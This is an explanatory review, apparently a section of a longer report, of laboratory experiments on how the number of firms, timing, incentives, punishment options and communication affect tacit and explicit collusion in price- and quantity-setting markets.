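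Without the curve, the average choice fell from 3.65 in the first 25 rounds to 1.23 in the second half of the session. With it, the average fell only from 3.37 to 2.62, and 2.62 was not significantly different from the Nash choice of 3. Median earnings in the second half were €9.56 without the curve and €6.01 with it.

Huck and colleagues suggest that people give up imitation because it earns so little, but stick with best replies because they earn enough to seem sensible. Participants who could see their best reply kept moving towards it and never found the more profitable outcome. If the same is true of larger groups, the slow drift towards collusion among the Santa Cruz trios may not occur among firms that know their own costs and demand.

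Cooperation between two people can survive a lot of practice, even though practice could undermine collusion by teaching them to defect before a known last round. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, but this stopped after about a week. About 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating even when this considerably reduced their earnings. The experiment did not test larger groups.

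### Reacting in a split second

In theory, fast reactions should help large groups sustain collusion almost as much as they help small ones. Suppose sellers in the running example earn profit continuously, notice cheating after one second, and then play Nash until the market closes. With two sellers, a cheater gains at a rate of 153 for one second and then loses at a rate of 136 for the rest of the session, so cheating is profitable only in about the last 2.1 seconds. With four sellers, the rates are 345 and 221, and cheating is profitable only in about the last 2.6 seconds.

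In strict theory, a known last round is still a problem. But a seller gains very little by cheating a moment before the others, and sellers who ignore such small gains can keep colluding almost to the end.

Experiments with two-player dilemmas support this reasoning. Horstmann describes one by Friedman and Oprea (2012), in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. When players could switch at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 90 per cent. The rate was lower when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and zero when each player made a single decision. Bigoni and colleagues (2015) also found high cooperation in continuous time, and it was higher when players knew when the game would end than when the ending was random.

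Horstmann objected that a single decision lacks both the repetition and the fast reactions of continuous play. Horstmann therefore compared the 60-round Karlsruhe markets of two and three sellers, described earlier, with continuous versions of the same markets. In the round-by-round markets, participants could take as long as they liked over each decision, and a session took about 30 minutes. The continuous markets also ran for 30 minutes, but the computer updated prices, quantities and profits every fifth of a second. The two versions involved 240 students in total.

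| Sellers choose | Sellers | Round by round | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 2 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Prices | 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Quantities | 2 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Quantities | 3 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

*Degree of tacit collusion based on prices or quantities, with Nash as the benchmark. Horstmann's averages leave out the first and last sixth of each session.*

Collusion was lower in continuous time in three of the four comparisons. Across all the markets, the estimated difference was 11 points, with a standard error of 5. The profit-based difference was larger, at 20 points, but with a standard error of 11 it was not significant at the usual threshold. All the round-by-round sessions were also run before the continuous-time ones, so a change in who took part could have contributed. The evidence that continuous time reduces collusion is therefore modest. Trios still colluded less than pairs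 in continuous time, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that it helps trios catch up.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

The results may differ partly because the experiments had different baselines. Friedman and Oprea compared continuous play with a single decision, which produced no cooperation. Horstmann's pairs of price setters were already close to full collusion with ordinary rounds, so faster reactions could add little. Horstmann's sellers also chose from 101 possible prices or quantities, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has only two choices, so each player can tell whether the other is cooperating.

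Trial and error may also work differently in continuous time. Friedman, Huck and colleagues explain that sellers who follow "win-continue, lose-reverse" reach the collusive outcome if they move simultaneously, but the Nash outcome if they take turns. Sellers in continuous time almost never move at the same moment. This could explain the lower collusion in Horstmann's continuous markets, although nobody tested it there.

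*Price Setting Rules and Competition* (Tam, 2023) suggests that dividing time into distinct periods also affects prices. Pairs of sellers set prices for an hour while demand switched between high and low every 20 seconds. Some could change their price at any moment, and others only every 20 seconds. Prices were clearly higher when sellers could change them at any time.

Shortening the interval from 20 seconds to 2.5 barely changed prices, though it should have brought most of the benefit if fast reactions were the reason. Tam concludes that each new pricing period prompts sellers to reconsider and undercut, while sellers without such prompts tend to leave a high price alone.

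Tam's results for pairs seem to contradict Horstmann's, but the two comparisons differ because Tam's pricing periods ended automatically, while Horstmann's rounds lasted until everyone had decided. Untimed rounds may give sellers enough time to think about the value of holding back, while timed periods may mainly draw their attention to the chance to undercut. An experiment could test this by comparing untimed rounds, timed periods and continuous play in the same market.

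Slower price changes can also help sellers collude. In *Price dynamics and collusion under short-run price commitments*, Leufkens and Peeters (2008) tested the theory that sellers earn more if each has to keep its price for a short time. The results supported the theory when the session had a random ending. The effect seemed to reverse when the ending was fixed, but the reversal was not significant.

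### What time can do for three sellers and for four

In another of Tam's experiments, groups of three sellers did not earn more when they could change prices more often. They set prices simultaneously, either once or four times in each period. Average profits were between 32.5 and 33.0 with one change and between 30.6 and 31.4 with four, compared with a Nash profit of 33. Sellers who could change prices four times undercut each other more often within each period. Profits were lowest in the version where, in theory, sellers had the most to gain from colluding.

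The best evidence that time helps three sellers collude is therefore still the Santa Cruz experiment, where some trios slowly learned to restrict output over many hundreds of rounds. Participants there knew little about their market and could collude by choosing the lowest output allowed. Well-informed trios in Karlsruhe colluded more in 60 rounds than the Santa Cruz trios did in 1,200, so a long session is neither necessary for collusion nor especially effective at producing it.

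There is less evidence on four sellers, and it gives less reason to think that longer or faster play brings collusion back. Horstmann did not test four sellers in continuous time. Tam cites an experiment by Haucap and Müller (2012) on petrol pricing rules, in which making four sellers commit to a price for a day did not affect the price level, though markets of four may already have been too competitive for a difference to show. The six Heidelberg markets are the most direct test of long play. All six failed to collude, which shows that 1,200 rounds with the same rivals, and full information about what each one produced and earned, are not usually enough. But six failures out of six would still be reasonably likely if a quarter of such markets could eventually collude, so the result does not show that four sellers never can.

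## Is it the number of firms or the change in incentives?

Groups of four sellers rarely collude, however long or fast they play, but their number may not be the reason. Adding firms to a standard Cournot market also changes the game each firm plays. In the running example, the Friedman index, which compares the gain from colluding with the gain from cheating, falls from 0.89 with two firms to 0.64 with four. Each firm's Nash output falls from 33 units to 19.8, and its collusive output falls from 24.75 to about 12.4. Experiments often keep the range of outputs that firms can choose from the same despite these changes.

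Hanaki and Masiliūnas try to separate the effect of the number of firms from the effect of these changes. They list three reasons why smaller groups might look more collusive. Fewer firms may find it easier to coordinate, they may have less to gain from cheating, or the collusive output may lie closer to numbers people like to pick, such as multiples of ten or numbers in the middle of the range.

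### Holding the incentives fixed

In their markets, a firm that produces q units while its rivals produce R in total receives a price of 81 − q − θR, and each unit costs 1. The multiplier θ sets how much the rivals' output lowers the firm's price. It equals 1 in a standard market, so every added rival pushes the price down further. In the rescaled markets, θ is 3/(n − 1), which makes θR three times the rivals' average output, however many rivals there are. (The 2021 version of the paper prints 1/(n − 1), but its results table and the 2022 revision both fit 3/(n − 1).)

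If the firms all produce the same amount, the benchmarks depend only on k = θ(n − 1), and the Friedman index is

F = 4(1 + k)/(2 + k)²

In a standard market k is n − 1, which gives the earlier formula, 4n/(n + 1)². In a rescaled market k is always 3, so the index is 0.64 and the collusive, Nash and competitive outputs are 10, 16 and 20 units per firm, whether there are two, three or four firms.

The 360 participants, at the Université Côte d'Azur, faced the same rivals for 20 rounds.

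| Market | Firms | Number of markets | Outputs allowed | Nash output per firm | Friedman index | Output ratio | Output ratio if choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 18 | 0–50 | 26.67 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Standard | 4 | 15 | 0–50 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Rescaled | 2 | 48 | 8–24 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled | 3 | 24 | 8–24 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
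| Rescaled | 4 | 24 | 8–24 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*The last column assumes that every output in the range is equally likely.*

The standard markets reproduced the usual difference between two firms and four. In the rescaled markets, going from two firms to four lowered the degree of tacit collusion, measured from Nash, by only 5 points, with a standard error of about 5. That result is hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 15 points, and the Karlsruhe experiment found falls of at least 35. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that incentives or the position of the benchmarks cause the number effect, rather than the number of firms itself.

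There is a similar result in public goods experiments, in which people decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Isaac and Walker (1988) found that people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four. The difference disappeared when they adjusted the payoffs so that each contribution returned as much to every member in the larger group as in the smaller one.

### Choosing with errors

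Hanaki and Masiliūnas explain their averages with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more profit are rarer. Each player also expects the others to make such mistakes. The chance of choosing an output is proportional to e^(λπ), where π is its expected profit and λ measures how sensitive people are to profit. If λ is zero, every output is equally likely. As λ grows, play approaches the Nash outcome. If λ is 1.5 and profit is in euros, people are about 4.5 times as likely to choose an output as one with an expected profit one euro lower.

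Errors push average output towards the middle of the range. In the standard markets the middle was 25, just below the Nash output for a pair but far above the Nash output for a group of four. At a λ of 1.5, the model predicts an average output of 26.8 for pairs and 20.6 for groups of four, or output ratios of 1.00 and 1.29. The actual ratios were 1.02 and 1.30. Some of this match is expected, because this λ is close to the value that fits the data best, but a single value fitting both market sizes is still notable.

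This account suggests that the range of choices matters more than the temptation to cheat. With four firms, θ is 1 in both the standard and rescaled markets, so demand, costs and Friedman indexes are identical. Only the range and labelling of the choices differ, but the output ratio was 1.30 in one market and 1.00 in the other. Rescaling cut the index for pairs from 0.89 to 0.64, but the pairs were no less restrained. The experiment therefore shows that a wide range of choices can make larger groups look more aggressive, but it gives little evidence that a lower Friedman index does so.

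The way choices were labelled also affected collusion. In the rescaled markets, participants chose a number from 0 to 16, which stood for an output from 8 to 24. For half of them a higher number meant more output, and for the other half it meant less. Reversing the scale raised the degree of tacit collusion by 24 points, about five times the estimated difference between two firms and four. This was mainly because many participants chose 10, which meant 18 units on the first scale, above the Nash output of 16, but 14 units on the reversed scale, below it.

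### Why the averages may mislead

None of the five kinds of market showed much restraint on average. Standard pairs produced slightly more than the Nash output. They chose an output closer to the collusive level than to Nash in an average of 5.2 of the 20 rounds, and groups of four did so in 5.1. The gap between standard pairs and standard groups of four came from overproduction by the groups of four, not collusion by the pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why large groups exceed the Nash output than about why some pairs stay well below it.

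In the rescaled markets, individual choices near the collusive output were more common in smaller groups. They occurred in 5.8 rounds with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four, and the differences between pairs and the larger groups were statistically significant. But output also varied more in pairs, with a standard deviation of 4.9, compared with 3.7 in groups of four. Someone picking whole numbers at random from 8 to 24 would also have a standard deviation of 4.9, and would land near the collusive output in about 5.9 rounds out of 20. The extra choices near the collusive output among pairs may therefore reflect scattered play rather than an effect of group size that the averages don't show.

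Hanaki and Masiliūnas attribute the scatter to feedback. A single rival's output varies more than the average of three rivals' outputs, so extreme outputs are more often the best reply in a pair. Quantal response equilibrium does not capture this, and λ has to be slightly negative to fit the rescaled pairs, as if people preferred less profitable options. A variant in which people favour whichever output is most often the best reply fits better overall, but it does not account for how rarely participants in standard groups of four produced nothing. They did so only about 2 per cent of the time, although it would have been the best choice in over 20 per cent of rounds.

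An older experiment also suggests that the number of firms has an effect of its own. In the price-setting markets of Dolbear and colleagues, pairs colluded and groups of four did not, although the Nash benchmark and Friedman index were the same for both. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) explain in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* that each firm's profit in that experiment depended only on its own price and its rivals' average price, much as profit in the rescaled markets depends on average output. Unlike the rescaled pairs, Dolbear's pairs colluded, so it was possible for larger groups to collude less.

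### Doubt about the other players

Even if payoffs stay the same, holding back is riskier in a larger group. A firm that holds back loses money if its rivals don't, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it is that at least one won't. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. The critical discount factor leaves it out because it is based only on whether a firm would cheat if it were sure that everyone else was colluding.

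Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, measured its effect with repeated dilemmas in which each player either cooperated or defected. Each player got $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated got $29, and one who cooperated while anyone else defected got $2. After each round, there was a 3/4 chance of another.

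Suppose a player is choosing between defecting throughout and cooperating until somebody defects. Cooperating in the first round costs $9, whatever the others do. If they all cooperate too, it earns an extra $9 in each later round, or $27 over the three later rounds expected. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others will cooperate is at least 9/27, or one in three. A player facing one other must be 33 per cent confident that the other will cooperate, while a player facing three others who decide independently must be 69 per cent confident in each, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33. The critical discount factor is 0.5 whether there are one or three others.

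The researchers also ran a version in which cooperating cost only $1, which lowered the required confidence enough to offset a larger group. The main experiment had 252 participants at the University of Pittsburgh, who each played 20 repeated games with changing partners.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in later rounds |
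|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

*Results from the last five games.*

At a cost of $9, cooperation almost vanished with four players. At $1, groups of four cooperated in later rounds nearly as often as pairs did at $9, as the theory predicts. The theory is less accurate for first rounds, where groups of four at $1 were much more willing to cooperate than pairs at $9. It also doesn't explain why groups of ten at $1 cooperated so much more than groups of four at $9, although both needed the same confidence to cooperate.

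Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions, keeping the cost at $9. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation rose from 18 to 60 per cent. When groups grew from two to four, it stayed high at first and then fell to 17 per cent over ten games. The same people therefore cooperated less in larger groups, though they adjusted more slowly when groups grew than when they shrank.

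These groups were unusually fragile because a single defector ruined the round for everyone else. In another version with four players and a cost of $9, only two had to cooperate for the group to succeed. Groups then succeeded in 25.5 per cent of rounds, compared with none when all four had to cooperate and 36 per cent for ordinary pairs. Needing fewer cooperators helped, but it also gave each player a reason to let others cooperate instead.

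Martínez-Martínez and Normann used a gentler rule, in which a player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated. They kept the main payoffs and the critical discount factor the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during games that lasted a minute on average. Pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine only 13 per cent. Pairs and trios learned to cooperate more over the 21 games. Groups of four or more did not, and they hardly ever reached full cooperation.

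By the same kind of calculation, players in the baseline version needed only about 12 per cent confidence in each of the others in a group of four, or 45 per cent in a group of nine, assuming everyone reacts within a tenth of a second. If reactions take a full second, the figures rise to about 26 and 60 per cent. Doubt about the other players therefore explains why cooperation falls as groups grow, but groups of four cooperated less than we would expect from such low thresholds.

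Another version of the experiment may explain why Hanaki and Masiliūnas found so little effect. When players could choose any level of cooperation on a slider, they cooperated far less, and each extra player lowered cooperation by only about 1 percentage point instead of 5. Firms in a Cournot market also choose from many output levels. With so many options, players may find it harder to tell whether a rival is cooperating, and if even pairs rarely cooperate, adding players can't reduce cooperation by much.

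### Punishing only the cheat

Firms in larger groups also find it harder to aim retaliation at a cheat. Suppose four firms in the running example are colluding and one raises its output from 12.4 to its most profitable level of about 30.9. If another firm retaliates by producing 10 more units, the price falls by 10. The cheat loses about 309, but the two firms that did nothing wrong also lose about 124 each. The retaliating firm earns about 86 more in that round than if it had kept its output at 12.4. To the other two firms, its retaliation looks just like a second firm cheating, especially if they see only total output.

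Real firms may be able to target punishment more precisely, for instance by cutting prices only in the cheat's home region. This might help solve what *Institutional authority and collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) calls a "collusion puzzle": collusion in experiments breaks down with three or more firms, while larger groups in real industries seem able to sustain it.

In *Collusion among many firms*, Roux and Thöni (2015) tested the idea in Cournot markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without the option of punishing a particular rival. The option increased collusion at every market size. Beyond two firms, the increase was larger in markets with more competitors. Roux and Thöni think this suggests a reversal of the usual view that collusion is easier with fewer firms.

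The running example shows why larger groups might benefit more. Cheating on full collusion brings an extra 153 in one round with two firms, 345 with four and 469 with eight. But the number of firms able to punish rises too. With two firms, the one rival would have to take 153 from the cheat to cancel the gain. With four, each of the three rivals would have to take 115, and with eight, each of the seven would have to take 67. This works only if enough rivals take part, and each may prefer to leave the punishing to the others, particularly if it is costly.

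Targeted punishment reduces the profit from cheating and gives firms less reason to doubt their rivals, who could also be punished. A small fine can serve as a message too. The results therefore show that different rules can help large groups collude, but not whether the cause is fear of punishment or greater trust.

### Changing the incentives but not the number

A useful test would be to give four firms the incentives of a standard pair. In Hanaki and Masiliūnas's design, this would mean setting θ to 1/3, which makes k equal to 1 and raises the index to 0.89. They instead gave pairs the incentives of a standard group of four.

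The explanations make different predictions for such a market. If small groups collude only because they coordinate more easily, the four firms would compete as hard as before. If collusion depends on the Friedman index, they would hold back as much as a standard pair. The noisy-choice model predicts that average output would depend heavily on the range of allowed outputs. Under that model, putting the Nash output in the middle of the range would stop four firms from overproducing but not make them collude.

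If strategic uncertainty is the problem, better incentives would help, but four firms would still collude less than two because each has three rivals to trust. To collude as much as two firms, they would need a larger improvement, like the cut from $9 to $1 in the repeated dilemmas. If the problem is that punishment hits everyone, changing θ would not solve it, because the firms still couldn't single out a cheat. It might even weaken retaliation, since each extra unit from one rival would lower the cheat's price by only a third as much as in a standard two-firm market.

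In the repeated dilemmas with four players, reducing the cost of cooperating raised cooperation in later rounds from 0.6 to 40.9 per cent, so the number of players is probably not all that matters. But the change reduced both the gain from cheating and the loss from cooperating alone, so the results don't show which of these reductions raised cooperation.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann separately varied the loss from cooperating alone and the gain from cheating. Making it more costly to cooperate alone lowered cooperation by about 9 percentage points. The Friedman index and the critical discount factor did not change, so neither could have predicted this fall, but strategic uncertainty does. Increasing the gain from cheating instead lowered cooperation by about 12 points. Protecting firms from exploitation when they hold back may therefore encourage restraint nearly as much as making cheating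 less profitable. This is less clear where firms can hold back by degrees, because neither change had a significant effect when participants used a slider to choose how much to cooperate.

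## Does communication restore collusion in larger markets?

If doubt about rivals stops larger groups from colluding, they should collude more once they can talk. A seller can then propose a price, see whether the others agree and complain if somebody cheats. Any resulting collusion is explicit rather than tacit, but comparing the same market with and without talk helps show what silent groups lack.

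### One minute of chat

Fonseca and Normann made this comparison in the price-setting markets described earlier, where the cheapest seller took all 300 buyers and the collusive price was 100. Their main design used 120 of the 168 students, with six markets for each group size of two, four, six and eight sellers. Every group first played 29 rounds without communicating. Participants then learned that they would play again with the same rivals and could type messages to the whole group for one minute before each round. They could write anything except insults or clues to their identity, and their agreements were not binding. This second part lasted 24 rounds.

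| Sellers | Price without talk | Price with talk | Standard deviation with talk | Gain from talk | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 9.3 | 43.1 | 87% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 30.1 | 75.3 | 80% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 42.9 | 62.5 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 35.3 | 54.1 | 55% |

*Average selling prices, leaving out the first five rounds. The standard deviation is across markets.*

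Prices rose in all 24 markets once sellers could talk. Groups of eight that talked charged slightly more than pairs that did not. Talking weakened the effect of group size on prices, but larger groups still charged less than smaller ones.

Talking raised collusion most in groups of four sellers. Pairs gained less partly because they were already halfway to the collusive price without talking, whereas silent groups of four showed almost no collusion. The effect of talking fell steadily from two sellers to eight when measured as a share of what each group could have gained.

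The gain may not peak at four sellers. Among groups of four or more that could talk, some stayed near 100 while others collapsed. With only six markets of each size, the 13-point difference between four sellers and six could easily be chance. Even the difference between two sellers and four has a p-value of 0.055.

### A failure to coordinate

With a 5/6 chance of another round, groups of four could in theory have sustained a price of 100 without communicating, but they ended up at 6. When they could communicate, the price rose to 81 even though the profit from cheating was unchanged, so the temptation to cheat can't alone explain the low price. The groups that couldn't communicate seem to have failed because no seller could be sure that the other three would keep their prices high too.

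In the silent groups of eight, sellers posted an average price of 29, although the average selling price was only 1.1. Fonseca and Normann attribute this gap to some sellers posting high prices to signal that others should raise theirs. A seller gives up almost no profit by charging 100 when the market price is 1, but the signal works only if every rival follows it.

But according to the same theory, groups of eight could not have sustained collusion with or without talk, and they still averaged 55 when they talked. Talk must therefore have done more than help sellers coordinate on one of the available equilibria. Perhaps it also made them reluctant to break their word.

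Larger groups can also collude more even when rivals don't communicate. Sonntag and Zizzo studied firms that delegated output decisions to middle managers and gave those managers informal nudges. When the managers deferred to authority, collusion increased in markets with four firms as well as in markets with two.

### After the talking stops

Sellers in the main design always played the silent part first, so practice could explain some of the rise in prices. Fonseca and Normann checked this with two more sets of six four-seller markets. Sellers in one set talked only in the first part, and those in the other never talked.

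The groups that never talked averaged 2.8 in the first part and 5.7 in the second, so practice alone had little effect. The groups that talked first averaged 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for the silent groups in the main design. One group charged more after the talking stopped.

The p-value for the 61-point gap is as high as 0.055 because the test ranks markets and ignores how far apart their prices are. If all six groups that had talked charged more than all six that had not, the p-value would have been about 0.002, so at least one group that had talked must have fallen back to the level of the silent ones. Prices also drifted down during the silent part, so the effect might have faded further in a longer session.

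The lasting effect supports the idea that silent groups fail to coordinate. If four sellers had needed constant reassurance to resist undercutting each other, prices should have collapsed as soon as the chat closed. Apparently, most of these groups needed to talk only until they had agreed on a plan and seen each other keep to it for a while.

### How sellers handled cheating

Most groups found a plan easily. In 14 of the 24 markets, every seller charged 100 in the first round with talk, often after someone had proposed 100 and the others had agreed. A few groups took turns instead, with one seller charging 99 and taking all the buyers while the rest charged 100. Nobody cheated on these arrangements, even though taking turns in theory requires more patience than sharing the buyers, because a seller who has just had a turn must wait for all the others to have theirs.

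Sellers cheated on agreements to share. Spells in which everyone charged 100 lasted an average of 10.8 rounds in pairs, 16.0 in groups of four, 4.3 in groups of six and 3.6 in groups of eight. Once the price had dropped below 99, the chance of everyone charging 100 in the next round was 19 per cent in pairs, 9 per cent in groups of four and 1 per cent in groups of eight.

Many of these sellers responded to cheating by first trying to talk the problem through, whereas the standard theory assumes that they respond by competing. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 cases in which someone broke an agreement by charging 99. In eight of them, the group kept the price from falling further in the next round. In one pair, the cheat apologised and offered to charge 100 next time while the other charged 99, which would make up for the lost sale. In a group of four, one participant wrote in capital letters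 that the cheat had betrayed their trust, and the group then went back to 100.

Groups could also be too forgiving. One group of eight kept to a price of 100 for 12 rounds before a seller charged 99. Another seller threatened a price war, the cheat apologised, and everyone agreed to continue. The cheat and a second seller undercut the others in the next round, and a third did so in the round after that. Each time the group argued about retaliating but decided against it. Two sellers later carried out the threat, but it had no effect, and the group never restored the agreement. The loyal sellers had a good reason to argue against a price of zero, because it would have hurt them as much as the cheats.

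### Which messages work?

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) examined what people need to say to collude. In their experiment, 346 students played a two-stage game in pairs. In the first stage, each player earned 60 if both chose a high price and 15 if both chose a low one. If one chose a medium price and the other a high one, the first earned 114 and the second lost 24. In the second stage, they could coordinate on outcomes worth 120, 90 or 30 to each.

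The second stage lets players reward or punish each other for what they did in the first. Two players who collude throughout earn 60 + 120 = 180 each. A player who cheats in the first stage and then faces the harshest punishment earns 114 + 30 = 144. Collusion is therefore worthwhile if both players expect that punishment, but not if they expect cheating to go unpunished.

Participants played 20 of these games with changing partners, the first ten in silence. By the tenth, only 4 per cent chose the high price in the first stage. Cooper and Kühn then allowed different kinds of communication:

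| Communication | High prices in the first stage |
|---|---|
| Proposals for the first stage, chosen from a menu | Rose at first, then almost disappeared |
| Menu that also covered what to do after cheating | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first stage | Rose, fell, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each stage | Rose and stayed high |

The longer menu allowed players to threaten the harshest punishment, but they usually proposed punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable. In free chat before the first stage, the most effective message was an explicit threat of the harshest punishment, which lowered the recipient's chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Players who promised to be trustworthy cheated less, but their promises had no significant effect on their partners.

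The success of chat before each stage contradicts the theory that Cooper and Kühn tested. After one player has cheated, both would still gain by agreeing on the outcome worth 120. The theory therefore predicts that players who can talk at that point will agree to skip any punishment, and that players will cheat because they expect this. Victims did forgive more often when they could talk again. But 57 per cent of the conversations after one player had cheated contained a reproach, and 48 per cent an apology. Cooper and Kühn suggest that an angry message itself punishes the cheater, at no cost to the sender.

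This result may not hold in every game. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible communication and cooperation*, found that talking before a two-stage game increased cooperation much less when players could also talk between the stages. Both experiments involved only two players, so neither shows who would carry out a threat in a larger group. The sellers in Fonseca and Normann's markets rarely made threats, and most of those they made came after someone had cheated.

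Other experiments also suggest that sellers need to discuss their plans. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) found in *Communication and Market Sharing* that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange verifiable information about past conduct, but substantially when they could exchange unverifiable statements about what they would do next. In a cartel experiment at the University of Potsdam, Andres found that talk raised prices only if participants were very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. The effect disappeared if a participant openly distanced themselves from the conversation.

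### Announcing a price is not enough

Firms that want to avoid an illegal conversation might announce their prices in advance and hope that rivals follow. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) compared such announcements with free chat, with students at Chapman University in California as the sellers. In some markets, each seller could announce one price before each round, without having to keep to it. In others, sellers could chat for a minute. The competitive price was 54 or 55 and the collusive price was 102.

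| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 57.7 | – |
| 4 | – | 59.2 | 93.4 |

*Average market prices in rounds 21 to 40, for sellers with identical costs.*

Announcements helped some pairs collude. Five of the 12 pairs settled on high, identical prices, but five others stayed near the competitive level, so the average increase was not statistically significant. Announcements had almost no effect on groups of three, and groups of four with announcements also stayed close to the competitive price. With free chat, the median price in groups of four was the full collusive price of 102, though only six groups took part.

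Harrington and colleagues explain why announcements are much less useful with a third seller. In a two-seller market, a seller who announces a high price has to convince only one rival. With three sellers, the second may believe the first but doubt that the third does, and the third could ruin the plan alone by undercutting. Chat can ease this doubt because sellers see one another agree.

Announcements also tend to lose their effect. In several earlier experiments, including those of Holt and Davis (1990) and Cason (1995), announcements raised prices at first, but prices then fell back towards the level seen without communication. Free conversation raised prices more, and the increase lasted.

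### Talk among quantity setters

In Cournot markets, communication can almost eliminate the effect of the number of firms on collusion. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran markets with the same demand and cost as the running example, where total output under full collusion is 49.5. Unlike in the price-setting experiment, each group played either with chat or without it, so practice can't explain the difference between the two conditions. The 180 participants formed nine markets with two sellers, nine with four and six with six in each condition.

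| Sellers | Total output without talk | Total output with talk | Degree of tacit collusion without talk | Same measure with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7 | 49.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 76.9 | 48.0 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 89.6 | 54.1 | −0.14 | 0.87 |

*Based on output, with Nash as the benchmark. A value above 1 means that sellers produced slightly less than the collusive output.*

Without communication, markets with four sellers produced close to the Nash output, and those with six produced slightly more. Communication brought all three market sizes close to full collusion, and the remaining differences in total output were not statistically significant.

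Fonseca and colleagues suggest that talk works better in quantity-setting markets than in price-setting ones because cheating does less harm to firms that keep their word. When one of six price setters undercuts the rest, the others earn nothing that round. When one of six colluding quantity setters in the running example cheats as profitably as possible, each of the others still earns about 238, compared with 408 if nobody cheats and 200 at the Nash outcome.

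Communication increased collusion less in trios than in pairs in *Communication in Cournot competition* (Waichman, Requate and Siang, 2014), which tested students and managers. Some participants could write freely, while others could send only standard messages. Students colluded slightly better when they could write freely, while managers behaved much the same either way. The 2010 version of the study, *Pre-play communication in Cournot competition*, reports the same difference between pairs and trios, and also reports that pairs colluded more than trios in every condition.

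This conflicts with the finding that four or six sellers gain more from talk than two. But trios do not always respond weakly to talk. Fonseca and colleagues mention a 2015 experiment by Normann and others in which three sellers who set quantities and could talk freely colluded almost perfectly. Balliet's 2010 review of communication in social dilemmas also found a stronger effect in larger groups, though it included few large groups.

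### Would firms choose to talk?

Explicit collusion is worth the risk only if it earns firms more than they could earn without communicating. Pairs may collude well enough without talking, while larger groups have to talk to collude at all. Fonseca and colleagues argue that this could explain why studies of prosecuted cartels find no clear link between the number of firms and the frequency of cartels.

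Which firms gain most from communication depends on whether the gain is measured per market or per seller. In the quantity-setting markets, communication raised the sellers' combined profit per round by 168 with two sellers, 841 with four and 1,308 with six, or by 84, 210 and 218 per seller. In the price-setting markets, the combined gain was largest with four sellers, but the gain per seller was largest with two, at about 6,500 per round compared with 5,600 with four and 2,000 with eight. If each firm weighs its own profit against its own fine, these results give no reason to expect cartels to be most common in markets with four firms.

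These are inferences, because the experimenters, not the participants, decided who could talk, and talking carried no penalty. Real firms face antitrust limits on what they can discuss, which may also apply to AI developers that want to agree on restraint. The threat of a fine would presumably stop some groups from talking, but it could make communication more effective among those that still talked. Andersson and Wengström (2007) found that pairs of price setters charged higher prices and colluded more stably when they had to pay to send messages.

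## What changes when firms are unequal or merge?

Sellers in most of these experiments were identical, so they could collude by dividing the market equally. Real competitors differ in costs, size and products. They also merge, which leaves fewer firms but often makes the remaining ones less equal. If inequality hinders collusion, a merger could make collusion easier or harder.

### Who should cut back?

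Suppose one of the two firms in the running example still makes each unit for 1, but the other's unit cost is 11. In the Nash outcome, the low-cost firm produces 36.3 units and earns 1,320, while the high-cost firm produces 26.3 and earns 693. Their joint profit would be highest, at about 2,450, if the high-cost firm produced nothing. But that firm would want compensation for closing, which the two can't arrange without communicating. Splitting that output equally wouldn't work either, because the low-cost firm would produce 24.75 units and earn 1,225, less than it earns by competing.

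Both firms would gain if each cut its Nash output by a quarter, but the low-cost firm would be more tempted to cheat. It would gain 97 a round from holding back and could make another 153 by cheating once, so its critical discount factor is 0.61. The high-cost firm would gain 136 and could make another 124, so its critical discount factor is 0.48. Collusion fails if either firm cheats, so it requires a discount factor of at least 0.61, compared with 0.53 for two equal firms. Moving about half a unit of output from the high-cost firm to the low-cost one would bring both firms' critical discount factors to about 0.54, but sellers who can't talk have no obvious way to find that division.

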